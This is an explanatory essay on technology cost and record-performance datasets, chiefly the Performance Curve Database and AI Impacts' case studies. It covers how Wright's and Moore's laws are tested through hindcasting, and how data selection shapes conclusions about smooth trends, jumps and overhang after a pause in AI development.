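# Technology cost databases and record-performance case studies as evidence about smooth trends, sudden jumps and overhang

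## What technology trend data measure

A performance curve shows how a technology's cost or performance changes over time or with the total amount produced. Engineers used early curves to estimate aircraft costs. Economists now use them to forecast energy prices, and researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) use them to debate whether technologies improve steadily or in leaps.

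Two public collections supply much of the evidence in that argument. The Santa Fe Institute hosts the Performance Curve Database, which holds yearly unit costs and production volumes for products as different as transistors and beer. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI will develop, compiled the discontinuous progress investigation, a set of historical case studies. Most of them follow a record, such as the height of the tallest structure.

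The best-known cost series is for solar modules. Farmer and Lafond (2015) report in *How predictable is technological progress?* that one watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money, and $0.82 in 2013. Adjusted for inflation, the price fell by a factor of about 2,330. Not all costs fall like this. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, and the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States has mostly risen.

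The land speed record, the highest speed that a person has reached in a vehicle on land, is a record-performance series. According to the magazine article *Already Broken*, the first record was 39.24 mph, in an electric car, and by 1904 Louis Rigolly had reached 103.56 mph. Craig Breedlove drove a jet-powered vehicle at 407.447 mph in September 1963, but his run was unofficial at first because the vehicle had only three wheels and the engine did not drive them. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* reports that the governing bodies changed their rules the next year, which shows that a record depends on what they decide to count.

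### Costs, quantities and records

Unit cost is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a product, such as a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Some series use the price instead, because companies seldom publish their costs. A price includes the seller's profit, so it can fall when competition increases, even if the cost of production stays the same.

These data measure how much money it takes to get one more unit of a technology. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, point out that a computer has a speed, a storage capacity and a size as well as a cost, and that no single number measures them all. They chose unit cost because it allows comparison across many technologies. The unit itself may also change, and where its quality rises, a cost series understates progress. A transistor on a modern chip performs quite differently from the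 separate component of the 1950s, and Farmer and Lafond make the same point about television sets, which have improved enormously.

Production figures can be annual or cumulative. Annual production is the output of a single year and indicates scale, which matters because a large factory can spread the cost of its machines over more units. Cumulative production is everything made up to a given date, and economists treat it as a rough proxy for experience. If a plant builds 100 aircraft a year for ten years, its annual production stays the same while its cumulative production rises from 100 to 1,000. If the cost per aircraft falls throughout, scale cannot be the reason. Alchian (1963), in *Reliability of Progress Curves in Airframe Production*, recalls that analysts estimating the cost of weapons in 1948 nearly made the embarrassing mistake of relating cost to the rate of output and ignoring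 the total number built.

A record series contains only the best performance so far, so it never goes down and is flat between records. It is evidence of what the most determined or best-funded people could do by a given date, but hardly any evidence of what an ordinary buyer could get. Flat stretches are hard to interpret because a record can stand when the next step is technically difficult or when nobody tries to beat it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* gives an extreme example. After the Egyptian pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Builders surely learned something in that time, but the record series doesn't show it. The best scores on machine-learning benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) also form record series, as *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) notes.

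### Reading the two kinds of plot

Researchers usually plot these data on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from $1 to $10 is as long as the step from $10 to $100. An ordinary axis, where equal distances represent equal amounts, can hide large proportional changes. If it were tall enough to show a solar price of $1,910, a fall from $8 to 80 cents would take up less than half a percent of its height, although a tenfold fall would matter a good deal to buyers. On a logarithmic axis, that fall takes up as much room as one from $1,000 to $100.

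Suppose a cost falls by 10% a year, roughly as the cost of solar modules has since 1980. A cost of $100 becomes $90, then $81, then $72.90. The yearly fall in dollars shrinks, but the ratio of each year's cost to the last stays the same, so the costs form a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against calendar years. The cost halves about every six and a half years. The generalised form of Moore's law is the hypothesis that each technology's cost falls by its own constant percentage a year.

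A steeper line means a faster fall, and a bend means the rate has changed. The solar line bends. A 2,330-fold fall over the 57 years from 1956 to 2013 averages almost 13% a year, so the decline before 1980 must have been faster than the 10% a year that came after.

Wright's law relates unit cost to cumulative production instead of time. It is the hypothesis that unit cost falls by a constant percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles. Going from 1,000 units to 2,000 therefore lowers unit cost by the same percentage as going from one million to two million. A plot of unit cost against cumulative production shows the law as a straight line if both axes are logarithmic, because equal ratios then cover equal distances on each axis.

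Our World in Data's *Learning curves* reports that cumulative solar capacity grew from 0.3 megawatts in 1976 to 578,553 megawatts in 2019, which is 20.9 doublings, while the price fell from $106.09 to about $0.38 a watt. The price therefore fell by a factor of 281, or an average factor of 1.31 per doubling, which is a drop of just under 24% each time. Our World in Data gets 19.3% from the same figures because it puts 0.31 into a formula that calls for the slope of the line, about 0.39. This error doesn't affect the 20% learning rate it quotes for solar modules, which comes from an average over many published studies. The gap between 20% and 24% shows that a learning rate can vary with the choice of data and endpoints.

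A hypothetical product with a learning rate of 20% shows how the two plots differ. Its cumulative production doubles every two years at first, then every four.

| Year | Cumulative production | Unit cost | Yearly fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $100.00 | – |
| 2 | 2,000 | $80.00 | 10.6% |
| 4 | 4,000 | $64.00 | 10.6% |
| 8 | 8,000 | $51.20 | 5.4% |
| 12 | 16,000 | $40.96 | 5.4% |

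All five points lie on a straight line when cost is plotted against cumulative production. When cost is plotted against time, the line bends in year 4, and someone who saw only that plot might conclude that the technology itself was becoming harder to improve. Both lines are straight only if cumulative production keeps doubling at regular intervals. Nagy and colleagues found that it roughly does so for nearly every technology they studied, which makes the two laws hard to tell apart. Their predictions would differ sharply if production stopped, because cost would stay constant under Wright's law but keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law.

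### Where the two laws came from

Theodore Wright published his study of aircraft costs in 1936, when he was director of engineering at the American aircraft manufacturer Curtiss-Wright. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* says that the mass production of cars and the dream of a family aeroplane had apparently inspired him. He plotted cost against each aircraft's place in the production sequence and found that the curve looked straight on logarithmic scales. He had little data, with fewer than 150 aircraft in one case and fewer than 40 in the other. Mishina suspects that Wright did not much care whether the horizontal axis showed cumulative output or the rate of output. A monthly rate would have been awkward to measure anyway, because there were so few aircraft and each took so long to build.

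Wright's explanations were that workers became more skilled, design changes interrupted them less often, the cost of setting up machines was spread over more aircraft, and better tooling let less skilled people do the work. His claim was narrow. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe it as a conjecture about a given model of aeroplane made in a given plant. Applying the same law to the world's output of solar modules over four decades extends it a long way.

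Boeing's wartime production of the B-17 bomber in Seattle is close to the kind of case Wright had in mind. Mishina reports that each airframe took 142,837 hours of direct labour in September 1941 and 15,316 in August 1944. A simple fit gives a fall of about 28% for each doubling of cumulative output. But in December 1944, when Boeing was winding production down, the hours had risen to 21,357. Cumulative output was still growing, so under Wright's law the hours should have kept falling. After the war, researchers were already asking whether the line is really straight, and *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry* (Asher, 1956) is a full report on that question.

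Gordon Moore's original observation was about the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component, not about how cost changed over time. Chips with too few components wasted packaging, and chips with too many were more often faulty. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes how Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964 and found the number doubling every 12 months. He extended the line to project 65,000 components for 1975, but called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" in a passage reproduced in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*. The Computer History Museum also records that he revised the doubling time to two years in 1975.

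Five points on a line, or data on 40 aircraft, cannot establish a general law, so later researchers looked at many technologies at once. Lienhard, and separately Koh and Magee, examined products unrelated to computing and proposed that exponential improvement was common, though usually much slower than in chips. Nagy and colleagues then compared competing laws on 62 technologies. The individual series are short. Farmer and Lafond, whose data largely overlap with those of Nagy and colleagues, often had only 15 or 20 yearly figures for a product. Both teams get around this by pooling the series. Their key assumption is that the same kind of process generates every technology's costs, and that only the rate and the size of the fluctuations differ.

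### Three claims about progress

People use these data as evidence for or against three claims. One is that progress is smooth enough to forecast. Nagy and colleagues conclude that it is, in the sense that the typical size of a forecasting error is predictable. Farmer and Lafond, for example, estimate a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They accept that trends sometimes break, but argue that the breaks are too small and too rare to ruin the forecasts.

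People disagree about whether large jumps are rare or common. AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and reported ten events that had abruptly and clearly pushed a trend ahead. This is consistent with the first claim, because the average cost of a product across an industry can fall smoothly while the best performance in some field jumps, and the two collections mostly measure these different things.

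The last claim is that a technology will catch up once people stop holding it back. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examines this claim because of a worry about pausing AI. If governments banned AI progress for five years while computer chips kept improving, developers could use the better chips as soon as the ban ended, which might cause a dangerously sudden surge.

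Catch-up growth is growth after a pause that is faster than the old trend and closes some or all of the gap the pause left. Suppose a technology's performance doubles every year, which appears as a straight line on a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis, until a war or a law stops all work on it for five years. The line is flat during the pause, and by the end the old trend would have reached a level 32 times higher. If performance then resumes doubling every year, it stays five years behind the old trend permanently, but if it doubles every three months, it rejoins that trend after 20 months.

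Overhang is the gap between what the technology achieves after the pause and what its improved inputs would already allow. An input is something the technology depends on but that improves separately from its design, as engines do for cars. The overhang can be smaller than the technology's shortfall from its old trend. Suppose better inputs and better design had each contributed half of each year's doubling, measured on a logarithmic scale. Five years of progress in the inputs alone would then allow a gain of a little under sixfold. Closing the rest of the 32-fold shortfall would still require the design work that nobody did during the pause.

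AI Impacts looked for exogenous pauses, meaning those caused by something outside the technology, because a pause caused by technical difficulty is a poor analogy for a ban. The closest it found to an example was the land speed record, which made little progress between 1939 and 1963.

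## How the Performance Curve Database was compiled and what it leaves out

The forecasting studies and AI Impacts' search for catch-up growth both draw on the Performance Curve Database, so both share its gaps. Béla Nagy and his collaborators built it at the Santa Fe Institute, taking cost figures from existing research articles, government reports and market research. They used every technology for which they could find enough data. The US National Science Foundation funded their study based on the database, and Boeing contributed.

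Farmer and Lafond name ten publications, dated 1984 to 2009, as sources for the database, and say that some data came from personal communications. Technologies usually appear in such publications for a reason. Nemet's 2006 paper, one of the ten, tried to explain why solar cells had become cheaper, and a product whose cost stayed flat would not have prompted such a paper. Farmer and Lafond trace the chemical data to a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The firm had popularised the experience curve among businesses, so its choice of products may have favoured those that followed the curve.

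### What one entry contains

An entry of the kind Nagy and colleagues used has one row for each year. In the transistor series, the columns are the year, the unit cost in 2005 dollars per transistor, and annual production. This series is among the longest, with 38 yearly costs in Farmer and Lafond's version.

Cumulative production is the running total of the third column, so it needs no separate source. The database's website can also plot cost against the total up to the end of the previous year. That total is the better measure if manufacturers need time to apply what they have learned.

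Farmer and Lafond estimate that the logarithm of a transistor's cost fell by an average of 0.50 a year, which means the cost itself fell by about 39% a year. At that rate, a transistor becomes roughly 100 million times cheaper over 37 years. The table below uses this rate, but its starting cost and production figures are invented.

| Year | Unit cost | Annual production (millions) | Previous cumulative production | Cumulative production |
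|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | $0.61 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | $0.37 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| 4 | $0.22 | 80 | 70 | 150 |

The zero in the first row is a weak point, because a running total that starts with the first year of data misses everything made earlier unless the compiler adds an estimate. As the table stands, cumulative production grows 15-fold while the cost falls by 78%, which gives a learning rate of 32%. If factories had already made 70 million transistors before year 1, cumulative production would grow only 2.75-fold, from 80 million to 220 million, and the same fall in cost would give a learning rate of 64%. The omission doesn't change the cost column, so it matters for Wright's law but not for Moore's.

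The cost of primary aluminium (metal made from ore, not scrap), by contrast, fell by about 2% a year across the database's 40 yearly figures, roughly halving over the whole period. The yearly changes had a standard deviation of 8%, so years of rising cost must have been common.

### The conditions for admission

Nagy and colleagues included a series only if the product's functional unit stayed the same throughout and they had figures for both production and unit cost or price. The series also had to cover at least ten years, with no missing years.

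A functional unit is what a series measures the cost of, such as a kilowatt-hour or a pound of ammonia. Each series must use the same unit throughout, which excludes one that begins with the cost of a whole television and ends with the cost per inch of screen. The quality of the unit can still change, as it did for the transistor.

Because the database requires production figures, it excludes any technology with only a cost history or only a performance history. Land speed records have no annual output, and neither do one-off projects such as particle accelerators, however well their builders document the cost. The database also excludes products whose makers keep their sales volumes secret.

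The ten-year minimum excludes recent inventions and products that left the market within a decade. Failed products tend to disappear quickly, so the minimum would exclude many of them even if someone had published their costs.

The rule against missing years excludes a series if its source skipped a year. It can also exclude a technology whose production stopped for a time, which matters for anyone using the database to study pauses. Most of the remaining series come from growing industries. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production in the database rarely falls by much. They would have liked more cases where it did, to better test the theory that cost depends on the scale of current production.

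### Why the counts differ

The 62 technologies are the series that met these conditions in 2013. The website had no such conditions. On its home page, the Santa Fe Institute team invited visitors to upload data on any measure of performance, in any format, with gaps if necessary and anonymously if they liked. A copy that survives on the writer Gwern Branwen's website shows 15 curves on this page, the first of nine. Nine full pages would hold 135 curves, the number of entries that AI Impacts reported in 2023.

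AI Impacts says most of the 135 curves have both average cost and production. The 15 newest curves on the home page don't fit that description well. Two are about solar cells, and the other 13 have names such as "Powered Distance" and "Stored Specific Energy", which suggest measures of performance. The larger number is therefore a count of what people put on the website, and doesn't show that the set of usable cost histories doubled after 2013.

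Farmer and Lafond took most of their 66 series from the database, added a few from elsewhere and removed near-duplicates, keeping the version with better or longer data, so their set is not just the earlier 62 plus four more. They were testing how cost changes with time, so they didn't need production figures. They also accepted shorter series, and five of the 66 have only eight or nine yearly values. The longest, for American milk, has 79, while no series in the 2013 study spans more than 39 years. Some duplication remains, since low-density polyethylene, a common plastic, appears in their table twice.

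They then kept only the technologies that were improving by a statistically significant amount, which left 53. For each series they took the yearly changes in the logarithm of cost and calculated

$$t = \frac{-\mu\sqrt{n}}{K},$$

where $\mu$ is the average change, $K$ is the standard deviation of the changes and $n$ is their number. A large $t$ means that the cost has fallen by more than random fluctuation would easily explain. Farmer and Lafond dropped a series if a technology with no real trend would have had at least a 10% chance of producing a fall that convincing.

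### What the test for improvement removes

The test selects for smoothness as well as improvement. American milk, primary aluminium and American corn all improved by about 2% a year, but their yearly changes had standard deviations of 2%, 8% and 17% respectively. Milk passed easily and corn failed. Aluminium passed with a p-value of 0.06, so it would have failed at the 5% level that many researchers use. Of the 13 rejected technologies, 11 became cheaper on average, some only slightly, but their records were too short or erratic for the fall to be statistically significant. The other two, crude oil and nuclear electricity, became more expensive.

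A count of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's table shows where the losses fell.

| Sector | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 43 | 39 |
| Energy | 10 | 4 |
| Computer and electronic hardware | 4 | 4 |
| Consumer goods | 4 | 3 |
| Food | 4 | 2 |
| Genomics | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 66 | 53 |

The screening changes the energy category most. It keeps photovoltaics, concentrating solar power, wind turbines and geothermal electricity, but drops crude oil, petrol, gas pipelines, gas-fired power, nuclear electricity and Brazilian ethanol. Six of the ten energy technologies had therefore given no clear sign of becoming cheaper, and looking only at the 53 would give the false impression that energy technologies reliably do. The result can also depend on which record of a product the compilers found. One magnesium series with 40 yearly values passed, while another with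 19 failed.

Restricting the sample is reasonable if the question is how predictable costs are once a technology is known to be improving. But the test for inclusion uses each technology's whole history, including the years the later hindcasts are meant to predict. A forecaster in 1970 could not have run this test and would have had to make predictions for some technologies that turned out not to improve.

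Farmer and Lafond find that technologies which improve faster fluctuate more, and they know of no reason to have expected this. The selection may also produce part of this pattern. With 16 yearly changes, a series passes the test only if $K$ is less than about three times the average yearly fall, so a slow technology must be steady to pass, while a fast one can pass even if it is erratic.

### Weaknesses in the data

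Some series measure physical inputs rather than costs. According to the list of units in Baselight's *Cost Of Different Technologies*, a copy of the data on a commercial site, the series for American cars is in gallons of fuel per mile, the milk series is in cows per million pounds of milk, and the corn series is in acres per thousand bushels. The milk and corn series leave out what a farmer pays for land, feed and machinery, so a crop could need less land every year and still become more expensive to grow.

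Farmer and Lafond say that a few of their series record prices rather than costs, and they treat mixing the two as a source of noise that consistent data would reduce. This is right if the difference between price and cost varies at random, but not if competition steadily narrows profit margins throughout a short series.

Changing quality is a problem even for electricity, which Farmer and Lafond consider a favourable case because a kilowatt-hour is the same in any year. Some of the rise in the cost of nuclear power has paid for cleaner and safer power stations, an improvement that kilowatt-hours don't measure. Economists can adjust for quality, but this requires extra data, and Farmer and Lafond judged the work prohibitive for so many products. They also said that dropping every questionable series would leave them with little to study.

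Nagy and colleagues accept that their data almost certainly contain significant errors whose size they can't determine. They argue that using many independent datasets should make the biases random, so that they largely cancel out. But the datasets are less independent than this requires. Chemicals make up about two-thirds of Farmer and Lafond's 66 technologies, and 34 of the 43 chemical series use the same unit, 1966 dollars per pound, which suggests a common source. The chemical series from the 1972 book also cover only a long boom with cheap oil. They end before the oil price rises of 1973, which made the raw materials for many plastics and solvents much more expensive.

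Farmer and Lafond tested whether their results depended on particular technologies. They removed about half of the 53 at random, repeated this 10,000 times, and found that forecast errors grew with time in much the same way. This shows that the result does not depend on a few products. The test can't correct for what the collection lacks, because a random half will still usually be about three-quarters chemicals and contain hardly any failures. Even black-and-white television, which eventually disappeared, sold in enormous numbers first.

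### Where to find the data

The original website may no longer work, so a copy is a safer source for the figures. The most convenient is Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023), which covers 1929 to 2013 and credits the underlying sources. Our World in Data allows reuse of its own work with credit, but third-party data remain subject to the original providers' terms. The Performance Curve Database's home page allowed free use with attribution.

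The copy on Baselight has one column for the year and 66 for the technologies. It has no production figures, so it can be used to test Moore's law but not Wright's. A researcher who wants to test both has to recover the production data from the original publications. The supplementary file in which Nagy and colleagues describe each of their 62 datasets is the natural place to start.

### Three other collections

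McDonald and Schrattenholzer's 2001 collection contains 42 learning rates for energy technologies, so it covers that sector more fully than the database does. It is also one of the ten publications behind the database, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. A learning rate reduces a technology's whole history to one number. Someone who has only the rate can't fit a different law to the data or see whether progress ever stalled.

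Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) instead organised their data by technological domain, a group of inventions that perform the same function in a similar way. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) reproduces the improvement rates that Benson and Magee calculated for 28 domains, including 14.3% a year for sending information by electrical cable and 65.1% for sending it by light. Each domain has a matching set of patents, with almost 34,000 for magnetic information storage. Researchers can use these patents to study why some technologies improve faster than others, and Benson and Magee's patent-based predictions came close to the observed rates.

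The two collections can give very different rates for related technologies. Benson and Magee's rate for magnetic storage is 31.9% a year. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a megabyte on a hard disk fell by about 44% a year, so a dollar bought about 79% more storage each year. Hard disks are only one kind of magnetic storage, and their series has just 20 yearly values, which could come from an unusually fast period. Both figures could be right, but they would lead to very different ten-year forecasts.

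The newest collection, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026), covers only solar and onshore wind power, but it has about 20,000 data points from individual countries, some going back 70 years. Farmer also co-wrote the 2013 and 2015 studies, so it continues the same research programme. The introduction gives the number of countries as 65 for solar and 68 for wind, while the methods section gives 102 and 111. The larger figures may include countries with data on installed capacity but little on cost.

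Their main measure is the levelized cost of electricity, the average cost of a unit of electricity over a power plant's life. They calculate it as

$$L = \frac{I\,C + O}{Y}.$$

Here $I$ is the investment per kilowatt of capacity, $C$ is the share of it that investors must recover each year, $O$ is the yearly cost of operation and maintenance, and $Y$ is the electricity each kilowatt of capacity generates in a year. Suppose a solar farm costs $1,000 per kilowatt, investors must recover 8% of that each year, operation and maintenance cost another 1%, and each kilowatt generates 1,200 kilowatt-hours a year. The electricity then costs $90 divided by 1,200, or 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

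A single global cost series hides differences between countries and between the parts of a project. Costs differ between countries by a factor of about ten. Since 1990, the price of solar modules and the other costs of building a solar farm have each fallen by about 12% a year. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. An entry for "wind power" in the Performance Curve Database would combine turbine prices with these other costs, and its rate of decline would slow as turbines became a smaller part of the total.

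The new data have familiar weaknesses. Only 1,671 of the points are levelized costs, and some of those are prices taken from long-term contracts or from the tariffs that governments guarantee to producers. Baumgärtner and Farmer note that early tariffs were often below the true cost. They also had to estimate most of the non-module and non-turbine costs by subtraction. Richer countries are overrepresented.

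They report that the components explain about 99% of the variation in national levelized costs, and treat this as a sign that the data are consistent. Some of that agreement probably comes from their method, because they had already adjusted the levelized costs to match their own assumptions about finance and maintenance, and for solar they calculated $Y$ by solving the same formula backwards.

A dataset can also have many data points but few independent observations. Baumgärtner and Farmer have non-module solar costs for 42 countries, but these costs fell in almost all of them at the same time. They estimate that the 42 national histories contain as much independent information as five separate series, or nine in another passage of the same paper.

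## Testing whether costs follow predictable trends

Several laws usually fit 15 or 20 yearly costs for one product about equally well. Nagy and colleagues therefore compared six hypotheses across all 62 of their technologies and judged each by how well it forecast later costs rather than how well it fit earlier ones.

### Six hypotheses about what lowers cost

In the formulas below, $y_t$ is the unit cost in year $t$, $q_t$ is production in that year, and $x_t$ is cumulative production up to and including that year. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ are estimated from the data. Each formula also has a random term, which the table leaves out.

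| Hypothesis | Formula | What lowers cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | $\log y_t = at + b$ | The passage of time |
| Wright | $\log y_t = a\log x_t + b$ | Experience |
| Lagged Wright | $\log y_t = a\log(x_t - q_t) + b$ | Experience up to the end of last year |
| Goddard | $\log y_t = a\log q_t + b$ | The scale of current production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | $\log y_t = a\log q_t + c\log(x_t - q_t) + b$ | Current scale and earlier experience |
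| Nordhaus | $\log y_t = at + c\log x_t + b$ | Time and experience |

Under Moore's law, cost falls over time, regardless of how much anyone spends or produces. Wright's law instead links falling cost to experience, measured by cumulative production. Because cumulative production cannot decrease, Wright's law also implies that manufacturers never forget what they have learned.

Goddard, in a 1982 article against the learning curve, attributed falling costs to economies of scale alone. If he was right, an industry that doubles its output and then halves it returns to its original cost, whereas under Wright's law its cost stays lower and continues to fall. The last two formulas each combine two causes and have three constants instead of two, which makes them harder to estimate from a series of only a dozen values.

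Moore's law gives the cost at a given date, such as 2030, while Wright's law gives the cost after a given number of units have been made, such as a million. Using Wright's law to forecast the cost in 2030 therefore requires first forecasting how many units factories will have made by then.

### Forecasting the past

Hindcasting means making forecasts from an earlier date using only the data available by then. For a series running from 1960 to 1980, for example, Nagy and colleagues would fit a formula to the costs of the 1960s by least squares, which chooses the constants that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the formula and the data. They would then use the formula to forecast the cost in every year from 1970 to 1980 and compare the forecasts with the actual costs. Next, they would add the data for 1970 and repeat the process from 1971. Doing this for every product and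 every possible starting year gave them 37,745 forecast errors, or about 7,500 for each of the five formulas in their final comparison.

They measured each error as

$$e = \log_{10} y - \log_{10}\hat{y},$$

where $y$ is the true cost and $\hat{y}$ is the forecast. If the forecast is $10 and the true cost is $20, the error is 0.30, because 10 to the power 0.30 is about 2. If the true cost is $5, the error is −0.30. The score treats being wrong by a factor of two as equally bad in both directions, and it makes no difference whether the product is a transistor or a power station.

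The procedure gives the production-based laws some advantage. For example, a forecast of the 1980 cost made with Wright's law from data up to 1970 uses the quantity that factories actually later produced, which nobody knew in 1970.

Errors get larger and more scattered as forecasts reach further ahead. Nagy and colleagues tried various transformations to make this growth regular, and settled on the square root of the error's absolute size. For a forecast $h$ years ahead, their model is roughly

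$$\sqrt{|e|} \approx \alpha + \beta h.$$

The intercept $\alpha$ and the slope $\beta$ depend on the formula, and each product has its own adjustment to both. Treating these adjustments as random draws from a single distribution reduces the number of parameters from 620 to 16. The model also accounts for the overlap between forecasts. Forecasts for 1980 made in 1970 and in 1971, for example, use nearly the same data and tend to miss in the same direction, so the 37,745 errors hold far less information than the same number of independent errors would.

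For the five formulas, $\alpha$ lay between 0.16 and 0.19 and $\beta$ between 0.024 and 0.028. The study's headline figure, growth of about 2.5 percentage points a year, refers to this square root, which rises by 0.025 a year, and not to a percentage of the cost. Squaring the root error and raising 10 to the power of the result converts it into a factor of cost, as the table does for an intercept of 0.175 and a slope of 0.025.

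| Years ahead | Root error | Error | Typical factor between forecast and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 0.425 | 0.181 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 0.675 | 0.456 | 2.85 |

A product with a ten-year forecast of $10 would therefore typically have ended up costing about $15 or about $6.60.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Over short periods, Goddard's formula was significantly worse than all the others. This suggests that experience matters, though Goddard's formula did well enough overall that scale probably matters too. Over long periods, the errors of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's formula grew significantly faster than those of Wright's law, and Moore's law did worse than Wright's with borderline significance.

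The differences between formulas are small. If one formula had the lowest intercept and slope in the range and another had the highest of both, their typical ten-year errors would be factors of about 1.4 and 1.7. Products differ much more. By the same calculation, a forecast for a product with the most favourable adjustments would be about 5% off after ten years, and one for a product with the least favourable would be off by a factor of 3.6. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. How far to trust a forecast therefore depends more on the product than on the formula used.

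Nagy and colleagues dropped Nordhaus's formula before the final comparison. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts had large and erratic errors, which is a typical sign of overfitting. Suppose, for example, that cumulative production doubles every year while cost falls by 10% a year. The fall could be due to time alone, to production alone at 10% per doubling, or to a combination in which time raises cost by 10% a year and each doubling lowers it by 18%. All three explanations fit equally well as long as production keeps doubling every year. Once cumulative production stops growing, cost would fall by 10% a year under the first, stay the same under the second, and rise by 10% a year under the third. In real data, small random fluctuations decide which combination fits best, so they can change the forecast drastically.

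### From a fitted line to a random walk

A line fitted to many years of data rarely passes through the latest point, so a forecast that follows the line can begin with a jump. Suppose the line gives $80 for this year and falls 10% a year, but the actual cost is $100. The forecast for next year is then $72, a 28% drop from the actual cost. Nagy and colleagues' solar forecast begins with a sudden drop because solar prices had risen for a few years before 2009. They considered starting each forecast from the latest cost but kept the fitted line, partly because that was the traditional way to use these laws and partly because it gave more stable errors.

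Farmer and Lafond made the opposite choice. In their model, a random walk with drift, each year's cost starts from the previous year's:

$$\ln y_t = \ln y_{t-1} + \mu + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $\mu$ is the drift, the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. After a year of unusually high cost, a forecaster using a fitted line expects cost to return to the line, while one using a random walk treats the shock as permanent and extends the old rate of decline from the new level. Permanent shocks accumulate, which would explain why forecast errors grow with time. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

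The forecast for $\tau$ years ahead is the latest log cost plus $\tau$ times the estimated drift. If that estimate comes from the last $m$ yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The first term comes from shocks between now and the forecast date. The second comes from error in the estimated drift. It grows with the square of $\tau$ because a small mistake in the yearly rate pushes the forecast further off every year. If the drift is estimated from only five yearly changes, the second term is larger than the first for forecasts more than five years ahead.

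Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the 53 technologies that had passed their test for improvement. They used six years of costs for each forecast and looked up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts. The estimated drift is the last log cost minus the first, divided by five, so the four years in between don't affect the central forecast. They did not expect such a short window to produce the best forecasts, but it let them make a great many, and they wanted to test whether the formula gives the right size of error.

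Farmer and Lafond divided each forecast error by the product's own estimated $K$, so that a two-fold miss on a steady product counts as more surprising than the same miss on an erratic one. Long series still carry extra weight because the test makes more forecasts from them, and about a fifth of all the forecasts come from the 79 yearly figures for American milk. They report that giving every technology equal weight made no qualitative difference.

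The errors grew with time at about the predicted rate but were too large at every horizon, with mean squared errors about twice what the formula implied. Farmer and Lafond therefore allowed for autocorrelation, a tendency for one year's shock to carry over into the next:

$$\varepsilon_t = v_t + \theta v_{t-1}.$$

With $\theta = 0.63$, an unexpected 10% rise in cost this year tends to be followed by a further rise of about 6% next year. Because shocks reinforce each other, cost moves further from its expected path, and over long periods this value of $\theta$ nearly doubles the variance. Some autocorrelation could come from using yearly averages instead of prices on a fixed date.

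Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 for $\theta$ because it made the predicted errors match the observed ones. When they measured $\theta$ in each series and averaged the results, they got only about 0.25, which was too low to explain the errors. They could not rule out that the model is wrong in some way, since it would be surprising if every technology had the same $\theta$. Still, the predicted errors matched the observed ones at almost all of the 20 horizons, which using a single value did not guarantee.

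### A ten-year forecast for solar modules

Farmer and Lafond's inputs for solar modules were a 2013 price of $0.82 a watt, $\mu = -0.10$, $K = 0.15$, $m = 33$ and $\theta = 0.63$. Multiplying the 2013 price by $e^{-0.10 \times 10}$, or 0.37, gives a median forecast for 2023 of about $0.30 a watt in 2013 dollars.

With autocorrelation, the variance of the error in the logarithm is

$$K^2\left[A + \frac{2\theta}{1+\theta^2}\left(\frac{m-1}{m}A - 1\right)\right],$$

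where $A$ stands for $\tau + \tau^2/m$, the bracket in the simpler formula. For $\tau = 10$, $A$ is $10 + 100/33$, or 13.03, and the whole expression is about 0.53. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.73. Two standard deviations either way correspond to dividing or multiplying the median by about 4.3, so the 95% range runs from 7 cents to $1.29. Without autocorrelation the standard deviation would be 0.54 and the range would run from 10 cents to 89 cents.

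The upper limit is higher than the 2013 price, so under this forecast the price might not fall at all in ten years, even though solar modules had one of the strongest downward trends in the data.

A forecast in this form also lets us compare two technologies. Farmer and Lafond imagined a competitor that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and was not improving. If solar's median price falls 10% a year, it takes about 11 years to fall to a third, so solar would have an even chance of being cheaper by 2024. Making the competitor's price more volatile doesn't change that date, but it makes the outcome less certain before and after it.

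### The same test for experience curves

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, rebuilt Wright's law in the same way. Their model links the yearly change in cost to the yearly change in cumulative production:

$$\ln y_t - \ln y_{t-1} = \omega(\ln x_t - \ln x_{t-1}) + \eta_t.$$

The exponent $\omega$ determines the learning rate, $1 - 2^{\omega}$, and $\eta_t$ is the random shock. The sample of 51 technologies was nearly the same as Farmer and Lafond's, but it left out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown.

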